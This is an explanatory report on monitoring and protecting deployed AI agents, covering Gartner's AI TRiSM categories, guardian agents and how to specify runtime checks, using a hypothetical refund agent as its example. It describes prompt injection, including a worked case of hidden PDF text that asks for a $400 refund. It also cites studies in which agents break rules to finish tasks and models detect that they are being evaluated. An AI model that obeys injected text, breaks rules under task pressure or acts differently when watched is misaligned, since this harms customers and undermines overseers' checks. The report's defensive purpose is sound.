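# Runtime monitoring and adversarial resistance for deployed AI: what the terms mean and how risk frameworks overlap

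## Deployed AI systems, their risks and the frameworks that address them

A deployed AI system is an AI model that an organisation has put into use, together with the instructions, data sources, tools and interfaces around it. Companies use such systems to answer customers, change bookings and transfer money. While running, these systems can malfunction, break rules or come under attack. Standards bodies, lawmakers, security groups and the companies that train the models have published rules or advice on how to monitor and protect them. The research firm Gartner, in *Tackling Trust, Risk and Security in AI Models*, groups the technical side of this work under the name AI trust, risk and security management (AI TRiSM). Many of the terms in these texts overlap in meaning but are not equivalent, so the basic terms need to be defined before the texts can be compared.

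*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a system as deployed once it is at least partly in operation. Even a trial version that serves one customer in twenty is therefore deployed.

### An agent that issues refunds

An online retailer might use an AI agent to handle its customer-service email. An agent is an AI system that calls tools and takes several steps towards a goal. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools and lets it take a range of actions at its own discretion.

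The model here is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text, which the retailer rents from the company that trained it. The retailer adds a prompt, a fixed text placed before every request that sets out the agent's job and limits. The agent may refund up to $100 on an order delivered within the last 30 days, and must pass anything larger or later to staff. For each case, the software also retrieves data such as order records, delivery dates and pages of the returns policy. The model cannot pay anybody on its own, but it can call three tools, which are functions for searching orders, sending email and paying refunds. The users are the customers who write in and the staff who take over difficult cases.

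When an email arrives, the software joins the prompt, the email and any retrieved records into one long text and passes it to the model. The model responds with a request to call a tool, such as the order search. The software runs the search, adds the result to the text and repeats the cycle until the model produces a reply to the customer. Much of the risk comes from two features of this loop. First, the retailer's rules, the customer's words and the contents of any attachment all reach the model in the same form, as text. Second, a refund changes something outside the conversation, so a later message to the customer does not reverse it.

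The company that supplies the model is the provider. The retailer is the deployer, because it puts the system to use. A firm that sold the retailer a finished refund agent would also be a provider, but of a system rather than a model. The model's provider does not know the retailer's refund records, and the retailer cannot inspect how the provider trained the model.

The deployer, though, has had to answer to the customer for the whole system. *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars. One small tribunal's decision does not settle the law elsewhere,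 but its reasoning would fit the refund agent closely.

### Three causes of harm

Harm from the refund agent can come from faults and drift, from breaches of policy, or from attacks.

A fault is wrong behaviour that nobody intended and no attacker provoked. The agent misreads a delivery date, say, or refunds $89 on an order of $39. Mistakes with money seem to be typical of such agents. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models on 26 simulated airline-service tasks with refunds, cancellations and changes to bookings. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, although the newest models committed far fewer violations overall. (Another language model did the judging, which the researchers list as a limitation.)

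Some faults are mismatches between what an agent tells the customer and what it does. View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026) relays the complaint of a Delta customer who asked the airline's AI assistant to cancel only her outbound flight. The assistant wrote that her return flight remained booked, but the refund record she posted listed both flights. Checking only the assistant's message would not have revealed the discrepancy. The evidence is one customer's account on a travel blog, and the cause may be the ticketing software rather than the model.

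Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. The refund agent's inputs drift if customers start letting software write their emails. This is already happening to some extent. In a survey of 1,000 US consumers by Capacity, a company that sells customer-service automation, 35% had used an AI agent to handle a service request at least once, according to ConsumerAffairs's *Could AI help you in your encounters with customer service?* The correct output for the same input can also change. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), from 1 January 2027 businesses must try to connect California customers who are stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call them back. The correct response to an email asking for a person will change on that date, even if the wording of the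 email is the same.

Unlike a fault, a policy breach involves a person or the system breaking a rule that applies. A legitimate user can do this without any technical trick. For example, a customer might falsely claim that a parcel never arrived, or an employee might paste a file of card numbers into the agent to speed up a batch of refunds.

The system itself can also break the rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents 97 office scenarios in which an agent could fully complete its task only by breaking a rule, for example by releasing a payment that still lacked one of two required signatures. When the rule was in an internal document, 12 open models broke it in 32.2% of runs on average, and in 43.6% when the surrounding software told the agent to keep going until the task was done. When the user stated the same rule in the task, the figures were 4.7% and 8.5%.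 Ignorance of the rule explains little of this, because in 98.3% of the document-rule violations that occurred when the software gave that instruction, the rule had already appeared in the text the agent received before it first used a work tool.

The averages cover a wide range, from 1.0% for one model to 89.7% for another under pressure. The scenarios also gave agents no permitted way to finish, so the rates do not measure how often agents break rules in ordinary work. They do support the narrower conclusion that the retailer's $100 limit is a weak control if it exists only as a sentence in a policy document. A control is any technical or organisational measure that reduces a risk. A payment tool that rejects larger sums does not depend on the model following the policy.

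In an attack, an adversary tries to make the system misbehave. For agents that read other people's text, the characteristic attack is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection. In the direct form, the attacker gives the instructions in the conversation, as when a customer emails the refund agent telling it to disregard the 30-day rule. In the indirect form, the attacker plants them in outside material that the model later reads, such as a receipt attached as a PDF. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) adds webpages and calendar invitations as possible carriers. FedScoop, a news site on US government technology, calls the same mechanism agent "hijacking". Both forms work because the model has no firm boundary between instructions to follow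 and content to interpret.

Zhang tried 100 direct injections across ten service domains on five widely used models and found airline support the easiest to exploit. The models had no working tools in these tests, so the results show only what they agreed to in a single reply, not actual payouts.

A pushy customer can be hard to tell from an attacker. Zhang counts ordinary customers' attempts to talk an agent into unauthorised refunds as prompt injection. A workable test is whether the text argues a case under the retailer's rules, truthfully or not, or tries to replace those rules. Under this test, a false claim about a lost parcel is a policy matter, while an instruction to ignore the refund limit is an attack.

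All three causes can produce the same entry in the payment log, an improper $400 refund, but they need different remedies. A fault needs a correction and a new test, and a dishonest claim calls for better evidence of delivery. After an injection, the retailer has to look for other emails from the same source, since an attacker who succeeds once will probably try again. Official documents do not always sort causes this way. NIST lists harmful behaviour by uncompromised models among the security risks of agents, alongside injection and poisoned training data, so documents may differ on whether an agent that breaks a rule unprompted is a policy matter or a security matter.

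### Why testing before release is not enough

The retailer should test the refund agent before customers use it, but a language model can respond differently to the same input, so passing a test once does not guarantee that the agent will pass it again. The usual score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, averaged over tasks. A customer-service department needs this kind of consistent success. If the agent handles a certain request correctly nine times in ten, and each attempt is independent, its chance of handling eight such requests correctly in a row is 0.9 to the power of 8, or about 43%.

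Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, with the setting for random variation at zero wherever the model allowed it. They scored each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, so a task scores 1 if all runs agree and 0 if half succeed and half fail. Consistency was low for all the models, including some that were much more accurate than their predecessors.

Inputs also change after release. The same researchers had a model reword each task in five ways without changing its meaning, as in changing "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Most models performed well when tools failed or returned data in a new format, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely. Owners of live systems also migrate databases, alter interfaces and update tools, so the refund agent that passed in March may be connected to a different order system by June.

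Tests also fail to reproduce some conditions of deployment, or reproduce them poorly. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) proposes measuring the coverage of tests for conversational agents as the share of items in a service policy that at least a given number of test tasks would violate. If no test email asks for a refund on day 31, the retailer has no evidence that the agent keeps to the 30-day rule. The agent's set-up may also differ. Going by the figures from Lee and colleagues, a test without the instruction to keep going would understate violations in a deployment that includes it. A harder problem is that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which, as Rao and colleagues note, raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use.

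Test results can also be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks: A Validity Audit of Tool-Calling Evaluation* (2026) describes a task in which the customer wanted to know the total cost of the remaining flights. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 and answered $708. The automatic checker failed this answer because it was checking for the number 1628. An error in the agent's favour would be worse for a deployer, who would have little reason to recheck a pass.

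Testing therefore needs to continue in some form after release. Post-deployment monitoring is any continuous or periodic measurement of an AI system in use. Runtime monitoring is the part that observes the system while it is handling requests. The retailer's accountants do post-deployment monitoring, but not runtime monitoring, if they review 200 past refunds every month. A program that briefly holds each refund to compare it with the order's value does runtime monitoring, and it can stop the payment.

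Such a program is a detector, and detectors make errors. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful events that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. Both rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many events are harmful. Suppose 10,000 emails reach the refund agent in a day and 20 of them contain an injection. A detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 18 attacks and about 100 of the 9,980 harmless emails. It misses two attacks, and only about one in seven of its alarms is real.

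### The kinds of framework

Several kinds of document address the retailer's risks. A market category, such as AI TRiSM, is a research firm's grouping of products and functions for buyers. A voluntary risk-management framework, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, sets out how an organisation can identify, measure and reduce its risks. A certifiable standard sets requirements that an independent auditor can check before issuing a certificate. A threat catalogue, such as NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, lists known ways of attacking AI systems, often with countermeasures. A law, such as the European Union's AI Act, imposes duties that public authorities can enforce. A model developer's own safety commitments are published promises about the tests and safeguards it will apply to its models, and it can revise them.

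These documents differ in who wrote them, how binding they are, and whether they address the model, the system or the organisation. A developer's commitments mostly concern the model, before the retailer has written a prompt or connected a payment tool. A threat catalogue applies largely to the system, because an indirect injection requires both a model and content for it to read. Certification to a management standard concerns the organisation, for instance whether the retailer has assigned responsibility for the agent and reviews its incidents. The retailer could hold such a certificate, rent its model from a developer that keeps all its commitments, and still run an agent with no limit on the refunds it can issue.

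Rao and colleagues cite an analysis by López-Dávila, who found that the international (ISO) standards under assessment define "AI system" differently from the EU AI Act. A retailer that reuses its list of AI systems from an ISO audit to comply with the Act may therefore leave out systems that the law covers.

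## What AI trust, risk and security management covers

Gartner defines AI TRiSM mainly in its Market Guides, reports for corporate buyers that describe a young market and name some of its vendors. A Market Guide does not rate those vendors, according to a passage that The Hacker News (2026) quotes. Gartner has changed what TRiSM includes several times since 2021, and the old lists are still in use. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *AI TRiSM*, a draft glossary entry, still gives the 2021 categories. A retailer that asks a supplier for "TRiSM coverage" therefore needs to say which version it means.

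### From five categories to six

The earliest edition on public record dates from 1 September 2021. Two months later ModelOp (2021), which sells model management software, listed the edition's five categories: explainability, ModelOps, data anomaly detection, adversarial attack resistance and data protection.

Explainability means giving a particular audience the reasons behind a model's behaviour. ModelOps, short for model operationalisation, is the governance of models throughout their working life. ManageEngine's *AI Trust, Risk, and Security Management Explained* lists testing, versioning, deployment and rollback as parts of ModelOps. ModelOps would let the retailer check which model and prompt the refund agent was using on a given day, and return to an earlier version if a new one went wrong. Data protection covers the security of the data and the privacy of the people it describes.

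Public accounts of data anomaly detection differ on which data the tools examine. Fiddler, a company that sells model monitoring, quotes the 2021 guide, in which the tools monitor production data, the data that reaches a working model. They check for drift, bias, attacks and data-entry mistakes, and ideally raise an alert before anything acts on the model's decision. ManageEngine describes the category as reducing errors in training data and correcting drift. A supplier could check training data carefully and still leave the emails coming into the refund agent unmonitored.

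Early accounts of adversarial attack resistance also predate the retailer's main problem. ManageEngine's examples include adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately manipulated inputs, and feature squeezing, which simplifies inputs to give attackers less room to manipulate them, for instance by reducing an image's colour depth. Reducing colour depth will not stop an instruction hidden in the text of a PDF receipt.

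Gartner's list has changed since 2021. In *What It Takes to Make AI Safe and Effective* (2023), Avivah Litan, a Gartner analyst and co-author of the guides, named explainability, privacy, model operations and adversarial attack resistance, but left out data anomaly detection. Gartner's later web article on TRiSM lists six items. It keeps adversarial attack resistance and data protection from 2021, replaces data anomaly detection with content anomaly detection, and adds AI application security. Explainability has become transparency, and ModelOps has become monitoring and operations. Both now cover applications as well as models.

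*What is AI TRiSM?*, an IBM explainer by Gomstyn and Jonker, is dated 24 December 2024, although Gartner may have revised the page since. The word "application" now appears in half of the items, which extends TRiSM from the model to the prompt, tools and interfaces around it. The article does not define content anomaly detection, which presumably means spotting unusual material entering or leaving the system, such as a reply from the refund agent that contains another customer's address.

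### The four layers of 2025

Gartner's most recent TRiSM guide appears to be the one published on 18 February 2025. IBM's *Gartner® Market Guide for AI TRiSM* offers that text, and EnforceAuth (2026), which sells authorisation software, still cited it as the definition in March 2026. TechTarget's *Understanding the AI trust, risk and security management market* (2025) lists a Gartner guide dated 27 November, but its summary mentions the same four layers, so it is probably the February guide with a later listing date.

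The 2025 guide divides TRiSM into four layers of technical capabilities that support an organisation's policies for every use of AI. Monitaur's *Market guide for AI trust, risk, and security management (TRiSM)* reproduces the definition. The top two layers, AI governance and AI runtime inspection and enforcement, arose with AI and are partly merging into a separate market. Below them, the information governance layer and the infrastructure and stack layer apply older kinds of technology to AI. Gartner's web article adds a fifth function beneath these layers, traditional technology protection, which is not specific to AI.

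The *Gartner AI TRiSM Market Guide* (2025) from Mindgard, a company that sells attack testing for AI systems, has the fullest public description of the layers.

**AI governance** tracks and evaluates AI systems. It includes an inventory, audit trails, model cards (short documents on a model's purpose and limits) and tests before and after release. Gartner's article describes these functions as offline, so this layer does not stop an AI system that is about to issue a refund.

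**AI runtime inspection and enforcement** uses software to check whether models, applications and agents are following the organisation's policies during live interactions. The software intervenes or alerts somebody when they are not. This layer does not include the inventory or the scheduled tests.

**Information governance** uses classification and access permissions to control which data an AI system can reach, but not what the system does with the data it is allowed to read. The refund agent needs the customer's address to do its job, and correctly set permissions won't stop it from emailing that address to someone else.

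The **infrastructure and stack** layer applies endpoint, network and cloud security to the machines and connections that AI runs on. Mindgard includes API key management in this layer. API keys are credentials that a program uses to identify itself to another program. This layer would not detect a payment request that has a valid key but is for the wrong amount.

Traditional technology protection, at the bottom, would include the retailer's rules for staff passwords. The payment tool's fixed $100 limit arguably belongs here too, since it would apply equally to a human clerk and an agent. If so, a retailer that considered only AI-specific products might overlook one of its most dependable controls.

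### The four mandatory features

Gartner also names four "mandatory" features that a product must have to count as part of the TRiSM market. The term places no duty on the organisation that buys the product. Gomstyn and Jonker list the features in what appears to be nearly Gartner's own wording.

An AI catalogue is an inventory of the models, agents and applications in use, including AI embedded in purchased software and AI tools that employees bring in. Data mapping records the data used to train or fine-tune each model, to give a model context for a query, and to feed an agent. For the refund agent, the map would show order records, delivery dates and the returns policy.

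Continuous assurance and evaluation measures performance, reliability, security or safety against baselines. It is done before deployment and continues afterwards "out of band", meaning outside the path of live requests. Runtime inspection and enforcement works on that path, checking connections, processes, communications, inputs and outputs for violations of policy and expected behaviour. It then blocks anomalies, repairs them automatically or forwards them to people or incident-response systems.

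Mindgard blurs this boundary by including real-time monitoring in continuous assurance. A buyer can tell the two apart by asking whether the product checks a refund before or after the money is sent.

The descriptions in Gartner's article and Mindgard's account are similar enough to suggest where each 2021 category fits in the 2025 layers, though neither source matches the two directly.

| Category in 2021 | Name in Gartner's web article | Closest place in the 2025 guide |
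|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Model and application transparency | AI governance, in documentation and audit trails |
| ModelOps | Model and application monitoring and operations | AI governance, in the catalogue and continuous assurance |
| Data anomaly detection | Content anomaly detection | Runtime inspection for single events, continuous assurance for drift |
| Adversarial attack resistance | Adversarial attack resistance | Continuous assurance for attack tests, runtime inspection for blocking |
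| Data protection | AI data protection | Information governance, with help from data mapping |
| No separate category | AI application security | Runtime inspection, and infrastructure and stack |

Anomaly detection and attack resistance are therefore no longer listed separately. A product could offer all four mandatory features without its seller stating how many attacks it withstands, so the retailer has to ask for that figure.

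The change also partly tests Gartner's forecast. According to ModelOp, Gartner predicted in its 2021 guide that the five categories would condense into two, ModelOps and data protection. ManageEngine, describing what seems to be a later edition, dates the consolidation around ModelOps and privacy functions to 2025–2028. By February 2025, the two functions consolidating were AI governance and runtime inspection instead. AI governance includes much of ModelOps, while data protection moved mostly to a layer that Gartner calls traditional. The forecast period has two years left, but the market does not seem to be heading toward the predicted pair.

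### Sorting the refund agent's controls

Six controls that the retailer might put around its refund agent fall into the layers as follows.

| Control | Layer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A register entry with the agent's model, tools and responsible manager | AI governance | It belongs to the catalogue and touches no live request |
| A rerun of the test emails whenever the order system changes | AI governance | It evaluates the agent away from live traffic |
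| A program that holds each refund and compares it with the order's value | Runtime inspection and enforcement | It can stop an action before the action takes effect |
| A permission to read only the orders of the customer who wrote in | Information governance | It limits the data within the agent's reach |
| A vault that stores the payment tool's key and replaces it every month | Infrastructure and stack | It protects a credential, whatever the content of the request |
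| A filter that removes card numbers from emails before the model reads them | Runtime inspection and enforcement, and information governance | It acts on live messages but depends on a classification of data |

The card-number filter fits two layers because somebody has to decide that the model should not see card numbers, and software has to find them in each email. In many companies a data team would make the decision and a security team would run the software. If the retailer starts to accept bank transfers, each team may assume that the other has added account numbers to the filter. The layers do not determine who is responsible, so the retailer should give the filter a single owner and list it once in its records, noting both layers.

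### Guardian agents and neighbouring markets

Since 2025, Gartner has described new markets that overlap with TRiSM. One is guardian agents, AI-based technologies that supervise other AI, which Gartner (2025) introduced in a June press release. Gartner distinguishes three uses. Reviewers check AI-generated content for accuracy and acceptable use, monitors track actions for a person or another AI to follow up, and protectors adjust or block actions while the system runs. At the retailer, a reviewer might read the refund agent's draft replies, a monitor might report a run of unusual refunds, and a protector might stop a payment. Gartner predicts that guardian agents will make up at least 10 to 15% of the agentic AI market by 2030.

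The first Market Guide for Guardian Agents followed on 25 February 2026. Orchid Security's *2026 Market Guide for Guardian Agents* describes guardian agents as a blend of AI governance and AI runtime controls, which places them in TRiSM's top two layers. Orchid, which sells identity controls for AI agents, also contributed the article in The Hacker News that lists the guide's three mandatory areas: visibility and traceability, continuous assurance and evaluation, and runtime inspection and enforcement. The last two repeat TRiSM features almost word for word, and the first seems to be an expanded version of TRiSM's catalogue. Data mapping no longer has its own heading, though it may be among the nine detailed features below the three areas.

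The article also describes six ways of delivering a guardian. A gateway, for example, is a control point that all of an agent's traffic should pass through, but it fails if a team connects its agent by another route. A module built into an agent platform can act faster but covers only that platform. Standalone oversight platforms collect logs from many systems, but many observe more than they intervene. Gartner argues that large organisations will need an independent layer of guardians above all their platforms, because a cloud provider can supervise agents in its own environment but not what happens once those agents call tools or delegate tasks elsewhere.

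The technical point is sound for a company with agents on several platforms. It matters less for a retailer with one agent and three tools, which could put its checks in the tools themselves. Gartner describes current deployments as mainly prototypes or pilots, so there is little field evidence. If the guardian is a language model that reads the customer's email, an instruction hidden in the email may mislead it as well.

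Gartner also treats AI governance platforms as a separate market. Lauren Kornutick, a director analyst at the firm, expects spending on them to reach $492 million in 2026 and to pass $1 billion by 2030. She says their essential capabilities include an AI inventory, data-use mapping, risk management, regulatory compliance and automatic policy enforcement at runtime. Including runtime enforcement conflicts with the TRiSM layers, in which governance works offline and a separate layer handles enforcement. A retailer therefore cannot tell from the term "AI governance" in a brochure whether a product can enforce policy at runtime, for example by stopping a refund.

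Kornutick supports the case for buying a governance platform with a Gartner survey of 360 organisations from the second quarter of 2025. Those that had deployed such a platform were 3.4 times more likely to achieve high effectiveness in AI governance. This is a correlation, and organisations that already take governance seriously are probably more likely to buy a platform.

"AI security platforms" are another category. IT-Online's *AI will take over half of all cybersecurity incident responses by 2028* (2026) reports Gartner's forecast that more than half of enterprises will use them by 2028 to enforce policies on use, monitor AI activity and apply consistent guardrails. One product that lists the refund agent, watches it and blocks its bad payments could therefore be sold under any of four labels. Buyers would do better to compare functions than labels, checking what each function inspects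 and whether it can intervene in time.

### TRiSM in academic work

Researchers also use the term, but they don't keep to Gartner's account of what it covers. Habbal and colleagues published a review of TRiSM frameworks, applications and challenges in the journal *Expert Systems with Applications* in April 2024, before Gartner introduced the four layers. Gomstyn and Jonker cite the review for the benefits of TRiSM in healthcare and finance, including better model monitoring and safeguards against attacks and unauthorised access.

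They also take from it the case of a Danish body that tested the fairness of models overseeing financial transactions. According to ManageEngine's more detailed account of the same case, the Danish Business Authority (an "association" in IBM's account) set up a framework for monitoring models, periodically checked their predictions against fairness tests, and used the framework to manage 16 AI tools. Gomstyn and Jonker say that customers' trust increased, but neither account gives before-and-after measurements. The case shows that an organisation can run such checks across a group of models, but not how much the checks improved the results.

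Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *TRiSM for Agentic AI*, applied AI trust, risk and security management to systems in which several language-model agents work together. They selected 180 studies and grouped the field under explainability, ModelOps, application security, model privacy and governance. Their abstract lists these five pillars but gives the total as four. The scheme is closer to Gartner's 2021 list than to the 2025 layers. It has no pillar for runtime inspection or anomaly detection, and it places anomaly detectors under application security and drift monitoring under ModelOps.

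Raza and colleagues also define governance differently from Gartner. Their definition covers compliance with privacy laws, accountability, auditable records and the rights of the people whose data a system uses, while Gartner's governance layer centres on the catalogue and on evaluation. A retailer could keep a complete catalogue with regular test results and still have nobody to handle a customer's request to delete her data. The paper by Raza and colleagues is a conceptual survey without benchmark tests, so it offers a way to sort controls but no evidence on whether organisations that use all the pillars have fewer incidents.

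### Whether the category is useful

The strongest argument for TRiSM is that it connects functions that companies often buy and run separately. According to Mindgard, the 2025 guide found that TRiSM projects often expose silos between teams and push companies to reorganise across them. These functions depend on each other in practice. Runtime inspection can only protect agents connected to it, and an agent missing from the catalogue is easily left out. Checking a refund against an order requires correct, accessible order data. When an inspection finds a new kind of injection, the people who maintain the tests should hear about it.

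Computer Weekly's *Generative and agentic AI in security*, an opinion piece, argues that TRiSM moves governance from static policies to technical controls that operate continuously. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, agents often broke rules that appeared only in an internal document. This supports the need for such controls, but the experiments do not show that an organisation needs Gartner's category to build them.

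No single product covers all of AI trust, risk and security management. Le's *Arize AI Listed In 2021 Gartner Market Guide for AI Trust, Risk* quotes Gartner's 2021 advice that buyers would typically need a portfolio of tools. Four years later, by Mindgard's account, Gartner still found that no vendor addressed every risk.

A more serious weakness is that outsiders can hardly check what TRiSM requires. Gartner reserves the full guides for its clients, and most other readers get them from a vendor that offers a copy for their contact details. Vendors also write most of the public summaries, and their interests can affect the content. In its announcement, EnforceAuth calls the fourth layer "traditional access control", which is close to what the company sells and much narrower than infrastructure and stack. It also claims there to cover all four layers, but cites no independent test.

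Many vendors advertise that a Gartner Market Guide names them as a "representative vendor". According to the disclaimer that Fiddler and others reprint, Gartner does not endorse any vendor in its research, which consists of opinions and should not be read as statements of fact.

An organisation also cannot be certified for TRiSM. The mandatory features describe products, and Gartner's public material contains no test procedure or pass mark for auditing a company. "TRiSM-compliant" therefore has no fixed meaning in a contract. The retailer could use the layers as a checklist for gaps, but its contract should name specific controls, such as a requirement that the supplier's software hold any refund larger than the value of the order.

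### Gartner's forecasts

Gartner's numbers are quoted more widely than its definitions, and not always accurately. In 2023 Litan wrote that Gartner expected organisations that put AI transparency, trust and security into practice to see a 50% improvement in adoption, business goals and user acceptance by 2026. ITPro's *Gartner urges CISOs to adopt new forms of trust and risk management* presented this expectation as something Gartner had "found", and changed the 50% improvement to a possible advantage of up to 50%.

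In February 2025 Gartner also predicted that, through 2026, at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions would come from internal violations of company policy rather than malicious attacks. By violations, Gartner means oversharing of information, unacceptable use and "misguided AI behavior". The forecast bears directly on how a company should divide its effort. A year later the guide to guardian agents, as quoted by Polygraf AI, repeated the prediction for AI agents, keeping the 80% threshold and extending the period through 2028. AgilePoint's *Market Guide for Guardian Agents*, a vendor's download page, omits "at least" and the end date, so the forecast reads like a permanent fact.

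Neither Gartner's public pages nor the vendors that quote the figure explain how Gartner arrived at it. Palo Alto Networks' *Gartner Market Guide* mentions 318 senior executives involved in data security shortly after the forecast, but does not connect the two. In any case, a survey of executives would record opinions or recollections rather than count transactions. There seems to be no published comparison of the forecast with recorded incidents, although its original period ends in December 2026.

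Such a comparison would first need a definition of an unauthorised AI transaction, and the result could depend heavily on it. Suppose the retailer traces 50 improper refunds in a year, 20 to the agent misreading something, 20 to customers falsely reporting lost parcels, and 10 to prompt injection. The misreadings count as misguided AI behaviour, and the injections are attacks. The false reports broke the retailer's rules, but the customers who made them are not internal to the company. The internal share is 80% if the false reports count as policy violations, 40% if they count as attacks, and 67% if the retailer leaves them out.

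The forecast also measures the number of transactions, not the money lost. Ten successful injections could cost more than forty ordinary errors if the attacker targets the largest refunds the payment tool allows. Gartner's figure gives the retailer reason to look for oversharing and mistakes as well as attacks, but the retailer should base its budget for each on its own incident records.

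## Specifying runtime inspection and enforcement

Gartner's definition of runtime inspection and enforcement is too broad to test a product against. The retailer first has to decide what the software inspects, what it checks this against, where in the system and when the inspection takes place, and what happens afterward.

### Five choices

Inspection can cover inputs, retrieved content, outputs, tool calls and whole sequences of actions. Checking one of these gives little assurance about the others, because a harmless email can carry a harmful attachment and a polite reply can accompany a wrong payment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two such checks in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software for developers. One program scans files, webpages and other tool results before the agent reads them, and another evaluates each risky action before the agent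 carries it out.

The software also needs something to compare these with. Written policy supplies limits, such as the refund agent's $100. Lists of known attack patterns supply typical wording, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, but can miss new phrasings. Comparing activity with expected behaviour, say 15 to 25 refunds an hour, can reveal problems nobody foresaw, but depending on the threshold, it can also set off an alarm when a faulty batch of kettles causes a rush of honest claims.

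The check can run in the application's own code, at a gateway or at the model provider. Code inside the retailer's payment tool can read the order's value directly, and the agent cannot pay without running that code. A gateway can cover many agents. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, the payroll software company Gusto routes its agents' tool traffic through a proxy with tool guards and prompt inspection. A provider can inspect the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, which customers normally cannot access. But without the retailer's records, the provider cannot tell a correct refund from an incorrect one.

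Checking an action before it runs adds a delay but can prevent the action, while checking afterwards avoids the delay but can only help with recovery. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a coding agent, Codex, that runs low-risk everyday actions freely inside a sandbox (a restricted environment) and stops for review before higher-risk ones. The retailer could require a check before any action it cannot reverse. An order search changes nothing and can run at once, while refunds and outgoing emails should wait. Chat replies that appear on the screen word by word fall in between. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks a reply in batches while the model is still writing and blocks the rest if it finds harm, though by then the customer has already read the beginning.

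After the check, the software can allow, edit, block or escalate. Editing includes removing a card number or adding a warning. When the scanner in Claude Code finds a suspicious webpage, it passes the page to the agent with a warning to treat the content with suspicion. The task can continue after a block. Anthropic returns each denial to the agent with a reason, so that it can look for a safer way. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

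Four checks on the refund agent, specified in this way, might look as follows.

| Inspected | Against | Where | When | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text from attachments and order records | Known injection patterns | Application code | Before the model reads it | Allow, or add a warning |
| Each refund request | $100 limit, 30-day rule, value of the order | Payment tool | Before payment | Allow, or escalate to staff |
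| Each draft reply | Record of what the tools did in this case | Gateway | Before sending | Allow, or block and redraft |
| All refunds to one customer over 90 days | Expected pattern of claims | Log database | Every night | Escalate to the fraud team |

A supplier whose product performs only the attachment scan could truthfully advertise "runtime inspection". The product would not stop a single wrong payment.

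### What "continuous" can mean

Rao and colleagues put "continuous" in quotation marks when they define monitoring. The quotation marks are justified because a supplier may use the word for a check on every transaction, on a sample, or at a fixed interval.

Only a check on every transaction can stop every kind of refund the retailer has forbidden. The check must also use little enough compute to run thousands of times a day.

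Sampling suits slower and more careful review. Suppose again that 20 of the day's 10,000 emails contain an injection, and that staff read a random 5% of all emails. The chance that their sample includes at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. On average, staff read one of the 20 each day and leave the other 19 unread. Over several weeks, the samples give the retailer a fair estimate of how common injections are.

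A check that runs at fixed intervals can cover every transaction, but it finds problems late. If a program reviews all refunds once an hour, a bad one can go unnoticed for nearly an hour, while about 400 more emails arrive. An attacker who has found a phrase that works can use it many times in that time. A contract that promises continuous monitoring should therefore state the share of transactions covered and the longest time between an event and the result of its check.

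### One refund request

Suppose a customer writes that her $89 headphones arrived 12 days ago and one side is silent. She attaches a PDF receipt in which somebody has hidden a line of white text telling the agent to refund $400.

The card-number filter and an injection scan correctly let the email through, because the email itself is an ordinary complaint. The scan of the attachment is the first chance to find the attack. In this example, that scan misses it because the wording is new.

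The text then goes to the model, where the provider may run checks that enforce its own rules rather than the retailer's. For instance, Anthropic's classifiers in the work by Cunningham and colleagues screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not for $400 refunds.

The model calls the order search and receives the order's value and delivery date. This result should also go through the injection scan, since an order record may contain free text, such as a delivery note a customer typed at checkout.

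Next the model requests a refund of $400. The payment tool compares the request with the $100 limit and the $89 order, refuses it and sends the case to staff. It can do this without examining the PDF. Anthropic uses the same reasoning for Claude Code. An attempt to send secret credentials to an outside address is wrong whatever prompted it, so the program that judges actions doesn't need the file that contained the instruction.

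The agent may still draft a reply saying $400 is on its way. The reply check compares the draft with the payment record, finds no payment and blocks the message. A similar comparison might also have caught the discrepancy in the Delta customer's case.

Staff receive the email, the PDF and the reason for the refusal. They refund $89 and search for other cases with the same hidden line. If the line had told the agent to email the customer's address to a stranger, the system would have needed to check the recipient's address instead of the payment.

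### Rules, classifiers and judges

A fixed rule is a condition in code, such as "refuse any refund above $100". It takes almost no compute, adds no noticeable delay and gives the same answer every time. Few other methods are better for checking amounts and dates.

Rules do much worse when detection depends on the meaning of text. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on recorded runs of coding agents. In some runs the agent went wrong at a labelled step, for example by sending data to an outsider. A set of 847 pattern rules flagged 86% of these runs, but over three-quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. *StepShield* therefore measured the share of detected runs in which the first alert came between the violation and three steps after it. The rules scored 0.23, no better than the 0.24 expected from random timing, while a detector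 that interpreted the meaning of the steps scored 0.89.

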